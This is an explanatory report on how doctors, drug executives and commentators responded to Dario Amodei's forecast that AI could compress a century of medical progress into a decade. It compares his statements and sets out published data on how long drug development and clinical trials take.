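# How scientists and commentators answered Dario Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in ten years

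## What exactly did Amodei forecast?

Since October 2024, Dario Amodei has argued publicly that AI could fit as much as a century of medical progress into ten years. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, and he worked in biology and neuroscience before moving into AI. He repeated the forecast on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq.

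Nine days earlier, in a video for prospective investors, Amodei had made a stronger claim, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Many of the doctors, drug developers and journalists who answered him were responding to the video. The two statements differ in substance as well as tone. Both are based on an essay, but neither includes all of its conditions.

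### The three statements

The forecast first appeared in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on Amodei's own website. He argued that AI could give the world "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". That period starts when what he calls powerful AI arrives, not when the essay was published. By powerful AI he means, roughly, AI that outdoes Nobel laureates in most fields and can carry out long projects by itself, in millions of copies. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, but that it could also take much longer. "Everything I'm saying could very easily be wrong," he wrote. He also said that his predictions for particular diseases rested on no rigorous methodology and would almost certainly prove wrong in the details.

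He updated the start date in January 2026, when a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, put powerful AI as little as one to two years away, Fortune (2026) reported. In August he conceded on social media that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that the most effective reply to critics would be "actually curing cancer" and other diseases, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026).

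On 10 November 2026 Anthropic released a video version of its roadshow, the presentation a company makes to investors before listing its stock. The video runs to about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), but most of the attention went to one sentence, the roadshow line. Constantin (2026) quoted it in full in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*. After naming cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, Amodei said that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He added, "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". In his account, doing it right includes managing the risks of AI well enough that society continues to trust the company to operate.

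Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, chose their words more carefully in a letter to investors, which the company first published with its original filing for the share sale. They wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". They expected it to speed up biology and medicine profoundly, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The list is longer than the one in the video, though it omits mental illness, but the founders wrote only "potentially" and gave no deadline. They claimed far less for the present. Anthropic already works with drug companies, and according to Constantin the founders wrote that this work can cut the time needed to write up a clinical trial "from months to minutes".

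In remarks on 19 November, when Anthropic made its stock market debut (Dina, 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*), Amodei said that sufficiently powerful AI, working alongside people, could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. The company shared the remarks afterwards. The wording here is a paraphrase from Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026), but the magazine quoted his caveats directly: "At this point, all we have are early results," and "experiments and clinical trials will still take time". He expected AI to speed up experiments and trials substantially too. As evidence, he said researchers in protein folding, drug design, cancer genetics and trial administration were finding that Claude let them work in a fraction of the time they would have needed a few years earlier.

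In the same remarks, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will stay under human control. He named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as the dangers, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) reported from a transcript. If a century of progress depends on powerful AI, and Anthropic is willing to hold that AI back, the company's caution could delay the progress.

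Amodei also spoke about his father, Riccardo. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, Riccardo died of an illness that was then fatal in about half of cases, and within four years a new treatment had made it 95% curable. Amodei says there that whoever found the cure saved many people "but could have saved even more". Singh (2026) observed in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* that three or four years can look like quick progress to a scientist looking back on a career, while a family can lose someone in that time. The story explains why Amodei talks about medicine in terms of speed.

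### How they differ

| | 2024 essay | Roadshow line | Debut remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he promised | 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 | Four kinds of disease become "relics of the past" | A century of scientific and medical progress in a decade |
| How certain | "Could"; he calls it a guess | "Will", with "I think" before the date | "Could", in paraphrase |
| When the years begin | When powerful AI arrives | Now | When AI is sufficiently powerful; no date |
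| Diseases named | Most major ones, each with its own aim | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | None in the forecast itself |

In his 2024 essay, Amodei measures progress by what human biologists would have achieved without AI. A century of that progress could arrive on schedule without a cure for Alzheimer's, if human scientists would have needed 150 years to find one. To predict cures, Amodei therefore also needs to forecast what a century of ordinary science would cure.

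Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. The arithmetic supports "most", since a 2% annual fall would reduce the death rate by about 87% over a hundred years. He also calls reductions of 95% or more possible. At 2% a year, a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years, so he is counting on faster progress than the trend he cites.

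EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), published two days after the video came out, pointed out that his 2024 aims for the four diseases in the roadshow line were also uneven. He thought cancer would be the hardest to destroy completely and expected that some rare, difficult forms might persist. For Alzheimer's, he hoped for prevention but warned that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse, so someone who already has the disease could take "relics of the past" to promise much more than the essay does. He grouped heart disease with diabetes and obesity in a catch-all entry on improved treatment. Most mental illness, he wrote, "can probably be cured", but he added that he was no expert in psychiatric disease.

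Like the video, the 2024 essay was ambitious. Its list includes a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years, and it contains an earlier version of the image in the roadshow line. Amodei hoped that by the time his friends' children grow up, any mention of disease will sound to them the way scurvy or smallpox sounds to people today. He expressed this hope after several pages of qualifications.

The starting date determines when the forecast can be checked. "Less than a decade" from 10 November 2026 means before November 2036. Amodei wrote in the essay that an "aggressive" timeline for AI would put his whole list 7 to 12 years away, which from October 2024 means between late 2031 and late 2036. The roadshow statement therefore has almost the same deadline as the essay's fast scenario, but drops the condition that AI arrives that quickly. In January 2026 he estimated that powerful AI would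 arrive in 2027 or early 2028 at the soonest, so the five to ten years would end somewhere between 2032 and 2038, a window that includes the roadshow deadline. If powerful AI didn't arrive until 2032, the essay's forecast would move to 2037 at the earliest, and the roadshow forecast would already have failed by then.

The difference in certainty is a little less clear than the contrast between "could" and "will" suggests. In the roadshow line, "I think" hedges the date but not the outcome. The "could" in the debut forecast comes from a paraphrase, which is weaker evidence than a quotation because reporters change verbs when they paraphrase. EconoTimes, for example, turned "will be relics of the past" into a claim that AI "could" stop four diseases being major unsolved challenges. Still, the "could" is consistent with both the essay and the caveats that Open Magazine quoted.

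### The reasoning in the 2024 essay

Amodei's argument starts with a large supply of AI systems that can work as researchers. He defines powerful AI as able to do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials, directing experiments and controlling laboratory robots. It can work for hours, days or weeks without supervision. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or in teams. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

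Amodei stresses that he means a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysis. This AI would choose the experiments, tell people or robots to run them, and invent new methods of measurement when the old ones are too crude. He is answering a common objection from biologists, that AI can analyse their data better but cannot give them more or cleaner data.

To judge how much millions of such biologists would help, Amodei applies to intelligence a question economists ask about workers and machines, which is how much one more adds when everything else stays the same. More pilots, for example, add little to an air force that has run out of planes. Other factors also limit what intelligence can add: cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data may not exist, some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict, laws and habits constrain people, and physics constrains everything.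 In biology, he expects the first three to limit progress most, with human constraints joining them once trials begin. He therefore rejects the idea that superior AI would transform the world in days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, because over time intelligence can find ways around some of the obstacles, for instance by devising an experiment on cells that replaces one on animals.

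The forecast depends mostly on the next step in Amodei's argument. He argues that a surprisingly large share of progress in biology comes from very few discoveries. Major ones come about once a year and together arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools or techniques that open up a whole field. His examples include CRISPR, a method of editing genes; genome sequencing; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack a cancer and put them back. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if the world had many more talented, creative researchers.

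He gives several reasons. The same few people tend to make these discoveries again and again, which suggests skill rather than luck in a random search. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were often small and scrappy, so a lack of money was probably not what held them up. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so separate teams can pursue them at the same time. He offers AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, though he grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

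Amodei's headline figure assumes ten times the usual speed for five to ten years, which gives 50 to 100 years of progress. He is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea of 1,000 years in five to ten, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average speed as 100 in one. His reason is that research involves a fixed delay. Experiments take a certain time, and scientists must repeat and revise them a certain number of times to learn what they could not have deduced. One year is too short for those rounds, however many experiments run side by side, but ten years may be long enough.

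Amodei's argument has a gap between discoveries and medicine. The tenfold figure applies to the rate of major discoveries, and he extends it to the whole field by claiming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from them". His own numbers allow a rough check. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress, and only that half speeds up tenfold, the total moves at 5.5 times the old pace (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years then yield 55 years' worth of progress, which is just inside his range. But this sum assumes that the fast half and the slow half add together. If each new discovery has to pass through the slow half before it helps anyone, far less of the gain reaches patients within the decade. The obvious slow step is the clinical trial, and Amodei answers, in brief, that treatments which work very well get through trials faster.

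### From idea to approval

A treatment usually begins with an idea about a target, a molecule or process in the body that seems to drive the disease. Researchers then look for something that acts on the target, most often a chemical compound or an antibody, and adjust it until it acts strongly and selectively enough to be worth testing.

Preclinical work is the laboratory and animal research that comes before human trials. Scientists test whether the substance does what they hoped in cells and animals, how the body absorbs and breaks it down, and at what dose it becomes poisonous. If the results are good enough, the developer asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration) for permission to begin testing in people.

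Clinical trials test a treatment in people, usually in three phases. In phase 1, a small group takes the treatment so that doctors can see whether it is safe and what dose people tolerate. The group is often made up of healthy volunteers, but for cancer drugs it is normally patients. In phase 2, doctors give the treatment to people who have the disease to look for signs that it works, settle on a dose and watch for side effects. Phase 3 is a large test meant to prove the benefit. It is usually randomized, which means that chance decides who gets the new treatment and who gets the existing one or a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment.

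The outcome that matters to patients may be survival or keeping their memory. Researchers sometimes instead measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign, such as tumour size, that they expect to predict that outcome. The accuracy of these predictions varies by disease.

Approval is the regulator's permission to sell the treatment. The developer submits its laboratory and trial evidence, and the regulator's reviewers judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms for a particular group of patients. A treatment can fail at any stage before approval, including in phase 3 after succeeding in every earlier stage.

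Most of the examples in Amodei's debut remarks belong near the beginning of this path. Scientists can work on protein folding, drug design and cancer genetics before the first patient takes a drug. The administration of trials comes later, as do the trial reports in the founders' letter, but both are paperwork, and finishing it sooner does not shorten the wait for patients' results.

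## How far did the experts disagree with him?

Within two days of Anthropic releasing its investor video, a former health minister, a prominent cardiologist and the head of one of the world's largest drug companies had all rejected the video's forecast. All three think AI can help medicine, and the cardiologist and the drug executive are enthusiastic about it, but they objected to the forecast's timing. They differed on how unlikely the forecast was and, more importantly, on what they expect to happen instead.

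Much of the argument took place on X, where two versions of Amodei's sentence circulated. An account called NIK wrote that he had predicted the four diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". The journalist Meg Tirrell posted his exact words and asked, "What do you think, bio folks?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduced both posts in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, a collection of hostile answers published on 12 November. By then NIK's post had 2.45 million views.

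Diseases can become "relics of the past" through prevention alone, without being "cured", as smallpox did through vaccination. But over less than ten years the difference matters little, because the millions of people who already have Alzheimer's or heart disease would need effective treatment too. Anyone who thinks the cures are impossible by 2036 has good reason to reject Amodei's exact words as well.

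| Who | Position | Date in 2026 | What they were answering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Lauterbach | Former German health minister | By 12 November | Roadshow line | Impossible in ten years |
| Eric Topol | Cardiologist who studies AI in health | 10 November | NIK's paraphrase of the roadshow line | Impossible in ten years |
| Dave Ricks | Head of the drug company Eli Lilly | 11 November | Roadshow line, quoted exactly | Not likely |
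| Nicolas Kirchuk | Head of a cancer-drug company | 12 November | Roadshow line, quoted exactly | Very hard; a weaker goal is realistic |
| Stephen Davis | Cancer biologist in the drug industry | 11 November | Roadshow line, quoted exactly | "BS" |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Reported 11 November | No statement of Amodei's; a forecast of his own | An end to disease is possible within a decade |
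| Elon Musk | Technology executive | August | Amodei's remarks that month about curing cancer | "AI will do it" |

### Lauterbach and Topol: impossible

The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 reports in *Anthropic CEO：AI或在十年内攻克癌症、心脏病、精神疾病* (2026) that Lauterbach, who trained as a doctor, granted that AI could help somewhat against cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness but ruled out curing them in ten years. He left heart disease out of his list. He also asked whether people like Amodei know nothing about medicine or mislead the public on purpose, an accusation about honesty that doesn't bear on whether the forecast is right.

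Within hours of NIK's post, Topol called the goal "unattainable" and wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible", though he wished it would come true. In the same post he described himself as "very optimistic" about what AI will do for health. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, published before the roadshow, described him as a self-declared superfan of Hassabis, who endorsed Topol's book *Super Agers*. Topol would presumably like the AI optimists to be right, so his judgment that the goal is impossible is better evidence than the same judgment from a habitual critic of AI.

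The word "all" in Topol's sentence matters because the roadshow line covers four groups of diseases and fails if even one is still a serious problem in 2036. Suppose someone gave each group an even chance of disappearing by then and treated the four as independent. The chance of all four disappearing would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. They aren't really independent, since Amodei expects the same AI to defeat all of them. If all four had to disappear or persist together, the chance would be 50%. The realistic figure for someone with those odds lies in between, but a person can be quite hopeful about each group and still think the combined promise very unlikely.

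So "impossible" referred to a demanding claim. In these posts, neither Lauterbach nor Topol denied that AI could greatly speed up medicine, and neither addressed the 2024 essay's forecast. That forecast is consistent with everything Topol wrote.

### Ricks: not likely

Ricks used milder language. He told Tirrell that the outcome "would be amazing" but that "it's not likely", because scientists have yet to map most of biology and because "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent". By the second reason he meant that randomized trials are the slowest part of the process and so set the schedule for the rest. He said he was excited about AI in his industry but expected progress to be "steady and incremental".

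*礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, also carried the post and dated it 12 November. It spelled out the second reason, which is that finding a candidate drug faster does not make a company faster at proving that the drug is safe and works.

Ricks sounded less categorical than Topol, but he disagreed with Amodei more deeply. The steady, incremental progress he expected is incompatible with both the roadshow line and a century of progress in a decade. If Ricks is right, the 2024 essay is wrong about the pace of medicine as well as about particular diseases. Rich Law, whose main objection was a lack of biological data, made a similar forecast on X, where he said AI would bring "a few better drugs slightly faster".

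Ricks had been saying something like this for months, so he can't have formed this view to spoil Anthropic's share sale. In March, as Angelo (2026) reported, he said that AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry problems. In October he told the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that people may know only about 10% of biology, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026).

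The March remark is the most outdated, because it was a judgement of the models of that time, which have since improved a great deal. His November reasons don't depend on how good the models are, because even a far better model would start from the same incomplete knowledge of the body, and its drugs would still need trials.

Amodei accepts both of these facts in his essay, but he and Ricks disagree about how far AI could overcome those limits. Amodei thinks millions of AI biologists could invent the experiments needed to fill the gaps in biological knowledge. Ricks expects even very good AI to advance step by step because of those gaps. His post is only a few lines long and gives no estimate of how much faster those steps could become, so it can't settle the question.

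Ricks also has financial reasons both to play down AI's prospects and to promote them. Lilly's long experience of running trials is an advantage that would be worth less if AI made trials easy. But Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia are building a $1 billion drug discovery lab in San Francisco, where life scientists will work with AI engineers, according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). Ricks played down AI's prospects despite that investment.

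### A smaller goal, and some flat rejections

Of the critics, Kirchuk came closest to offering Amodei a revised target. He runs a precision oncology company, which matches cancer treatments to the biology of a patient's tumour. He thought the length of trials alone would make a cure in under ten years "very hard", because "a drug entering trials today reaches patients in the 2030s". He thought a realistic aim was "turning advanced cancer into a chronic disease people live with, like HIV".

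HIV drugs suppress the virus for as long as people take them, but they don't remove it from the body. If doctors could manage advanced cancer in the same way, far fewer people would die of it but more would be living with it, so judged by the number of patients, cancer would be further than ever from being a relic. However, the 2024 essay uses death rates to describe the progress so far, and by that measure Kirchuk's goal could take medicine a long way towards Amodei's. The two may disagree less about cancer deaths than their words suggest.

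Kirchuk's timing also leaves room for drugs that are entering trials now. One that reached patients in 2033 would arrive three years before the roadshow deadline of November 2036. His argument is stronger for drugs that nobody has discovered yet, which would presumably include a cure for most cancers. Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an "AI bull", agreed that timelines will get a lot shorter but pointed out that developers are not allowed to skip certain steps.

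Davis, who introduced himself as a lifelong cancer biologist in the drug industry, called the forecast "BS" but gave no argument. Someone who has spent a career trying to make cancer drugs learns how often promising ideas fail, so his opinion has some value. But readers can't check his impression, or tell from the post whether he found the cures, the deadline or AI's role absurd.

On 11 November Truman Dickerson of Business Insider published a collection of reactions to the video. Constantin reported the next day that it included objections from doctors and a biotech executive. Melinda Chu, a doctor at Saint Louis University who researches AI in medicine, and the biotech executive Rami Elghandour were among those who protested on X. TechSpot, which pointed to both posts, described a wider expert reaction close to Topol's. It said some experts agreed that AI could play an important part against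 cancer and Alzheimer's, but saw no chance of a complete cure within ten years because the trials take too long.

Chu and Elghandour mainly objected to Amodei making the forecast in a pitch to investors. Elghandour said that doing so reeked "of desperation". According to 每日经济新闻, Chu thought Amodei had made the forecast to drum up excitement for the share sale. Neither objection shows that the forecast is false.

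Chu also claimed that Anthropic had given no sign that it would contribute anything meaningful to these goals, which goes too far. Two weeks before the video, Anthropic announced partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines and said it had started its own drug discovery programmes, according to *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026). The company also acknowledged that most of this work was still preclinical. Some of it is aimed at rare childhood diseases, including forms of muscular dystrophy, which are not among the four in the roadshow line. It would be fairer to say that Anthropic had started the work but had little to show for it on the diseases Amodei named.

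### Who agreed with Amodei?

Among those who share Amodei's optimism, Hassabis has the strongest scientific record. He shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. He has said that AI could shorten the decade of work behind a new drug to a few weeks. He thinks this could bring an end to disease, or treatments for every disease, within ten years. The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported these views the day after the video. Hassabis hedges his forecast with "could", but it is broader than the roadshow line, which covers only four kinds of disease.

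The reports also leave unclear which part of the work Hassabis expects to shrink. In Jagran's account, he was talking about drug discovery, the search for a promising molecule. Ramesh reports that Hassabis said in a talk at the Indian Institute of Science that *developing* a new drug usually takes about ten years and that AI might cut this to months or even weeks. The whole path to approval, including trials, takes roughly ten years. No one could complete it in weeks if one of the trials followed patients for a year.

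Hassabis acknowledged that predicting protein structures is only one part of making a medicine, and that researchers still have to show that a compound works and avoids harmful side effects. If he meant that AI will find good drug candidates in weeks, Ricks would have little to dispute in his claim.

Another head of a large drug company has said almost the same thing. On a panel with Amodei well before the roadshow, Albert Bourla of Pfizer said AI was already cutting drug discovery from years to months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He then described steps that remain after AI has picked a target. For one kind of cancer drug, scientists have to pair an antibody with a protein that is common on cancer cells, then attach a "warhead" that kills those cells and spares healthy ones. Amodei himself said on the panel that drugs designed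 by AI would still need clinical trials and approval.

Musk's support is much weaker. In mid-August, Amodei spoke about winning public trust by curing cancer, remarks that Constantin (2026) covered in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. When the comedian Russell Brand drew attention to them, Musk replied, "AI will do it", according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says ‘AI Will Do It’*. He gave no date and no reason. The roadshow line came three months later, so Musk can't have been endorsing it, and his undated promise is compatible with a cure in 2060. His other statements are just as sweeping. In June he said that advances in synthetic RNA, a molecule that carries instructions to cells, could "cure almost anything".

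Other technology executives had also made claims about AI and medicine before the video came out. Angelo reported that in October 2025 Ruth Porat, Google's president, presented AI as the key to curing cancer. In early November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, forecast "significant strides" in health within 12 to 18 months, including in the treatment of disease. He thought AI might eventually make death a choice. His deadline for progress in health is much closer than Amodei's, but "significant strides" is so vague that almost any good year for medicine would satisfy it.

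Fidji Simo, a co-founder of ChronicleBio, was more guarded in August. She thought AI could eventually cure all diseases but warned that smarter models alone would not be enough, according to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. She said she disagreed with Amodei on most things but called his insistence on real medical results "spot on".

Some working scientists have also taken the 2024 essay seriously. In February, a cell biologist and geneticist told Fortune (2026), for an article on Anthropic's partnerships with two research institutes, that the essay had inspired him. That doesn't mean he agreed with it, though, and he was talking about the essay, which included conditions, nine months before the roadshow line.

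These people share Amodei's general outlook, but they weren't defending his roadshow remark. Musk, Porat, Brockman and Simo all spoke before he made it, and the newspapers quoted Hassabis as background. Most of them also run or help to run companies that sell AI. Hassabis's opinion deserves weight because of his scientific authority, but his commercial interest means it is not independent evidence.

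### How far can we trust this sample?

Tirrell put an open question to her followers, and Ricks, Kirchuk, Davis and Wong chose to respond, so their answers are not a poll of doctors or biologists. People who find a claim outrageous are more likely to reply than people who find it plausible or have no strong opinion. They also tend to reply briefly on X, which is why several of these experts gave little or no reasoning for their verdicts.

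Marcus, a committed critic, then made his own selection. He had just published an essay on why he wouldn't buy Anthropic's shares, and he called Amodei's claims "ludicrous" in the headline of his collection. He considers curing mental illness so quickly "absolute fantasy" and thinks cancer, being more than one disease, will take more than a decade to eradicate. In a post months before the video, he had already quoted Lilly chief Ricks's low opinion of AI's skill in biology and chemistry.

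Marcus seems to have searched widely for these posts. When he copied them, Topol's had 126,000 views and Ricks's had 88,600, but Davis's had 182 and Kirchuk's 178. He was looking for objections, so the lack of a defender in his collection doesn't show that Amodei had none. The collection includes several people who like AI, and Marcus pointed out that Topol was one of them. Their posts are the most useful because they show that someone can expect a lot from AI in medicine and still reject the ten-year deadline.

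Press coverage made the opposition look more uniform than these posts can show. *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026), an article in the Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica, said in its headline that the scientific community as a whole dismissed Amodei. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, presented the dispute as one between big technology companies and sceptical drug makers. That division is too simple, because Bourla and Ricks run drug companies and welcome AI, while Topol, who thinks the deadline is impossible, runs neither a technology company nor a drug company.

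Some of the coverage also included responses to other claims. Jagran reported that Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, had dismissed the AI leaders' timelines as complete nonsense. According to Ramesh, Leiden used the phrase "complete BS" in The Wall Street Journal to describe the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. That is a different forecast with a shorter deadline. Leiden probably has a low opinion of the roadshow forecast too, but his quotation isn't about it.

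It is unclear how the critics' commercial interests affect their views. Ricks, Kirchuk and Elghandour lead or have led companies that make medicines, and Davis has spent his career in the industry. They know from experience how drugs fail, which is the best reason to listen to them. They also earn their living from the present way of developing drugs, and a technology company promising to transform it could be a competitor as well as a supplier. But faster discovery would benefit most drug companies, so self-interest would not necessarily make their executives pessimistic.

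All five critics in the table had responded by 12 November, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, so none of them was answering Amodei's remarks at the debut. In those remarks, he conceded part of Ricks and Kirchuk's argument with a caveat about how long trials take. But the caveat doesn't address Ricks's expectation of incremental progress, which conflicts with the debut forecast as much as with what Amodei said on the roadshow.

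The journalist Rajiv Singh did respond to the debut itself. He thought Amodei's story about his father had given the public a way to judge how Anthropic uses its billions. The test would be whether treatments reach patients sooner than they otherwise would. Anthropic could pass it even if all four kinds of disease in the roadshow line were still common in 2036.

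## How long does a treatment take from idea to approval?

Several people who rejected the roadshow line, including Ricks and Kirchuk, cited the length of clinical trials. Rod Wong, the self-described "AI bull", extended the objection to the whole process. In the post, which Marcus reproduced, he asked whether someone could send Amodei a Gantt chart, which shows each stage of a project as a bar on a timeline. Wong argued that the process has a minimum length because developers "aren't allowed to skip" mouse experiments, manufacturing, dealings with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or clinical work.

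Others estimated how long human testing takes. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued on 4 December 2026 that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing. The magazine said no algorithm can skip that stage, so curing humanity's ills in less than a decade is impossible. Rich Law estimated five to eight years for clinical trials. A pseudonymous X account, masterlongevity, gave longer figures for the 20 most recently approved drugs, with a mean of 14 years and a median of 10 from first use in people to FDA approval. The account's answer was "a definite no" unless the miracle drugs were already in trials or very close to them.

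MIT Technology Review's figure of seven years for testing doesn't by itself rule out a cure by 2036, since it leaves almost three years to spare. But a drug that needed 14 years would miss that deadline even if human trials began today.

### From the first human test to approval

The FDA approved 440 innovative drugs between 2010 and 2020. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found when human testing began for 405 of them. The median time from then to approval was 8.3 years, and it stayed about the same throughout the period. Some drugs took more than 20 years. The two fastest, osimertinib for lung cancer and elexacaftor for cystic fibrosis, took less than three years, at 984 and 1,043 days.

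Other researchers chose slightly different start or end points. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) measured from the developer's application to begin human tests, and separated drugs that had used an FDA programme for speeding up development from those that hadn't. *Accelerating Drug Development*, a white paper by Smith, Hart and colleagues from the industry research company IQVIA, measured up to the first approval anywhere in the world. A study in JAMA Health Forum, reported in AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026), measured the time until insurance covered the drug. The figure in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers only treatments for rare diseases and ends when the developer applies for approval.

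| Study | Drugs | What the clock measures | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 405, approved in the US 2010–2020 | First human test to approval | 8.3 years |
| Wong and colleagues | 340, approved in the US 2015–2022 | Application to begin human tests, to approval | 7.0 years with a speed-up programme, 8.3 without |
| Smith and colleagues | Drugs first approved anywhere 2020–2024, except for COVID-19 | Start of phase 1 to first approval | About 8 years |
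| JAMA Health Forum study, in AJMC | 519, approved in the US 2014–2024 | First human test to insurance coverage | 9.3 years |
| *Clinical development and marketing application review times* | 72 for rare diseases, approved in the US 2020–2023 | First trial to application for approval | 7.2 years |

MIT Technology Review's seven years is therefore a fair figure for testing, excluding the regulator's review. The X account's median of 10 years is higher than any in the table, but with only 20 drugs, chance could easily shift it by a year or two. Its mean of 14 years is a poor guide to a typical drug, because a few slow ones can raise it. The antibiotic oritavancin, for example, took 223 months, more than 18 years, to reach European approval. According to *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, an earlier applicant had withdrawn its application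 and the developers had to adjust the manufacturing process several times. The median for all infectious-disease medicines in that study was 7.3 years, and two COVID-19 vaccines took eight months.

Some estimates are also longer because they add the stages together as if they were strictly consecutive, although developers sometimes merge them. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, adding 2.3 years for phase 1, 3.6 for phase 2, 3.3 for phase 3 and 1.3 for regulatory review. Smith and colleagues describe how Amgen let the phase 1 trial of its lung cancer drug Lumakras run straight into phase 2 and won approval about 2.8 years after testing began.

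The type of disease makes a fairly small difference to how long testing and review take. For successful cancer and blood disorder drugs, Wong and colleagues found a median of 6.3 years with a speed-up programme and 7.7 without. For neurology and psychiatry, the medians were 6.0 and 8.7. Drugs for heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol took longer with a programme (8.2 years) than without (7.0), but there were only 22 of them. The median was under ten years in all of these groups.

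All these medians leave out the drugs that failed. Of the 120 cancer drugs in *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval*, only 13 won FDA approval within eight years. Even with an eight-year median for successful drugs, a developer who starts testing one cancer drug today will probably not have it approved by 2034.

### From the first finding to a treatment

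Trials come after a much longer period of research. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, counted the scientific papers published over time on the targets of 138 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014. For 102 of the drugs, the number of papers typically grew slowly at first, then rapidly for a couple of decades, and then levelled off. The median year in which rapid growth began was 1974 for these drugs. The first trial came about 28 years after that growth began, and approval came 36 years after it began. Human testing and review took a median of only eight years.

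Researchers who chose a later starting point found shorter gaps. Eder and colleagues counted from the paper that identified the target or the first promising compound. For the first drugs of their kind approved between 1999 and 2013, they found a median of 22 years from that paper to approval. McNamee and colleagues compared the two methods and found that their own starting point fell 12 years earlier on average, which accounts for most of the difference. Cockburn and Henderson studied 21 especially valuable drugs approved between 1965 and 1992 and found an average of 25 years from the key discovery to the market.

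The finishing point varies too. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues worked backwards from very highly cited studies published between 1990 and 2004 to the first description of each treatment. The median gap was 24 years, according to the review *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*. The 17 years in the title is an often-quoted estimate of how long research takes to change medical practice, which Balas and Bohen reached in 2000 by adding together the results of several studies. In *How long does biomedical research take?* (2015), Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues considered the methods for measuring such gaps under-developed. None of these figures is precise, but all are well over a decade.

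Scientists proposed in the early 1990s that a build-up of the protein amyloid drives Alzheimer's disease. Lecanemab, which removes amyloid and modestly slows the patient's decline, won full FDA approval about three decades later, in 2023. Doctors also needed more than a decade to understand the side effects of such drugs and learn to manage them, according to UCSF Health's *UCSF expert examines the past and future of clinical trials*.

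These long gaps partly support Amodei's case. On McNamee's figures, more than three-quarters of the wait comes before the first trial, where Amodei expects AI to help most directly. If AI cut those 28 years to 2.8 and left the last eight unchanged, the total would fall from 36 years to 10.8. There may also be neglected ideas for AI to pick up. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports that only a quarter of the major laboratory discoveries with clear medical promise had led to a clinical trial after 20 years. Some of the rest were presumably dead ends.

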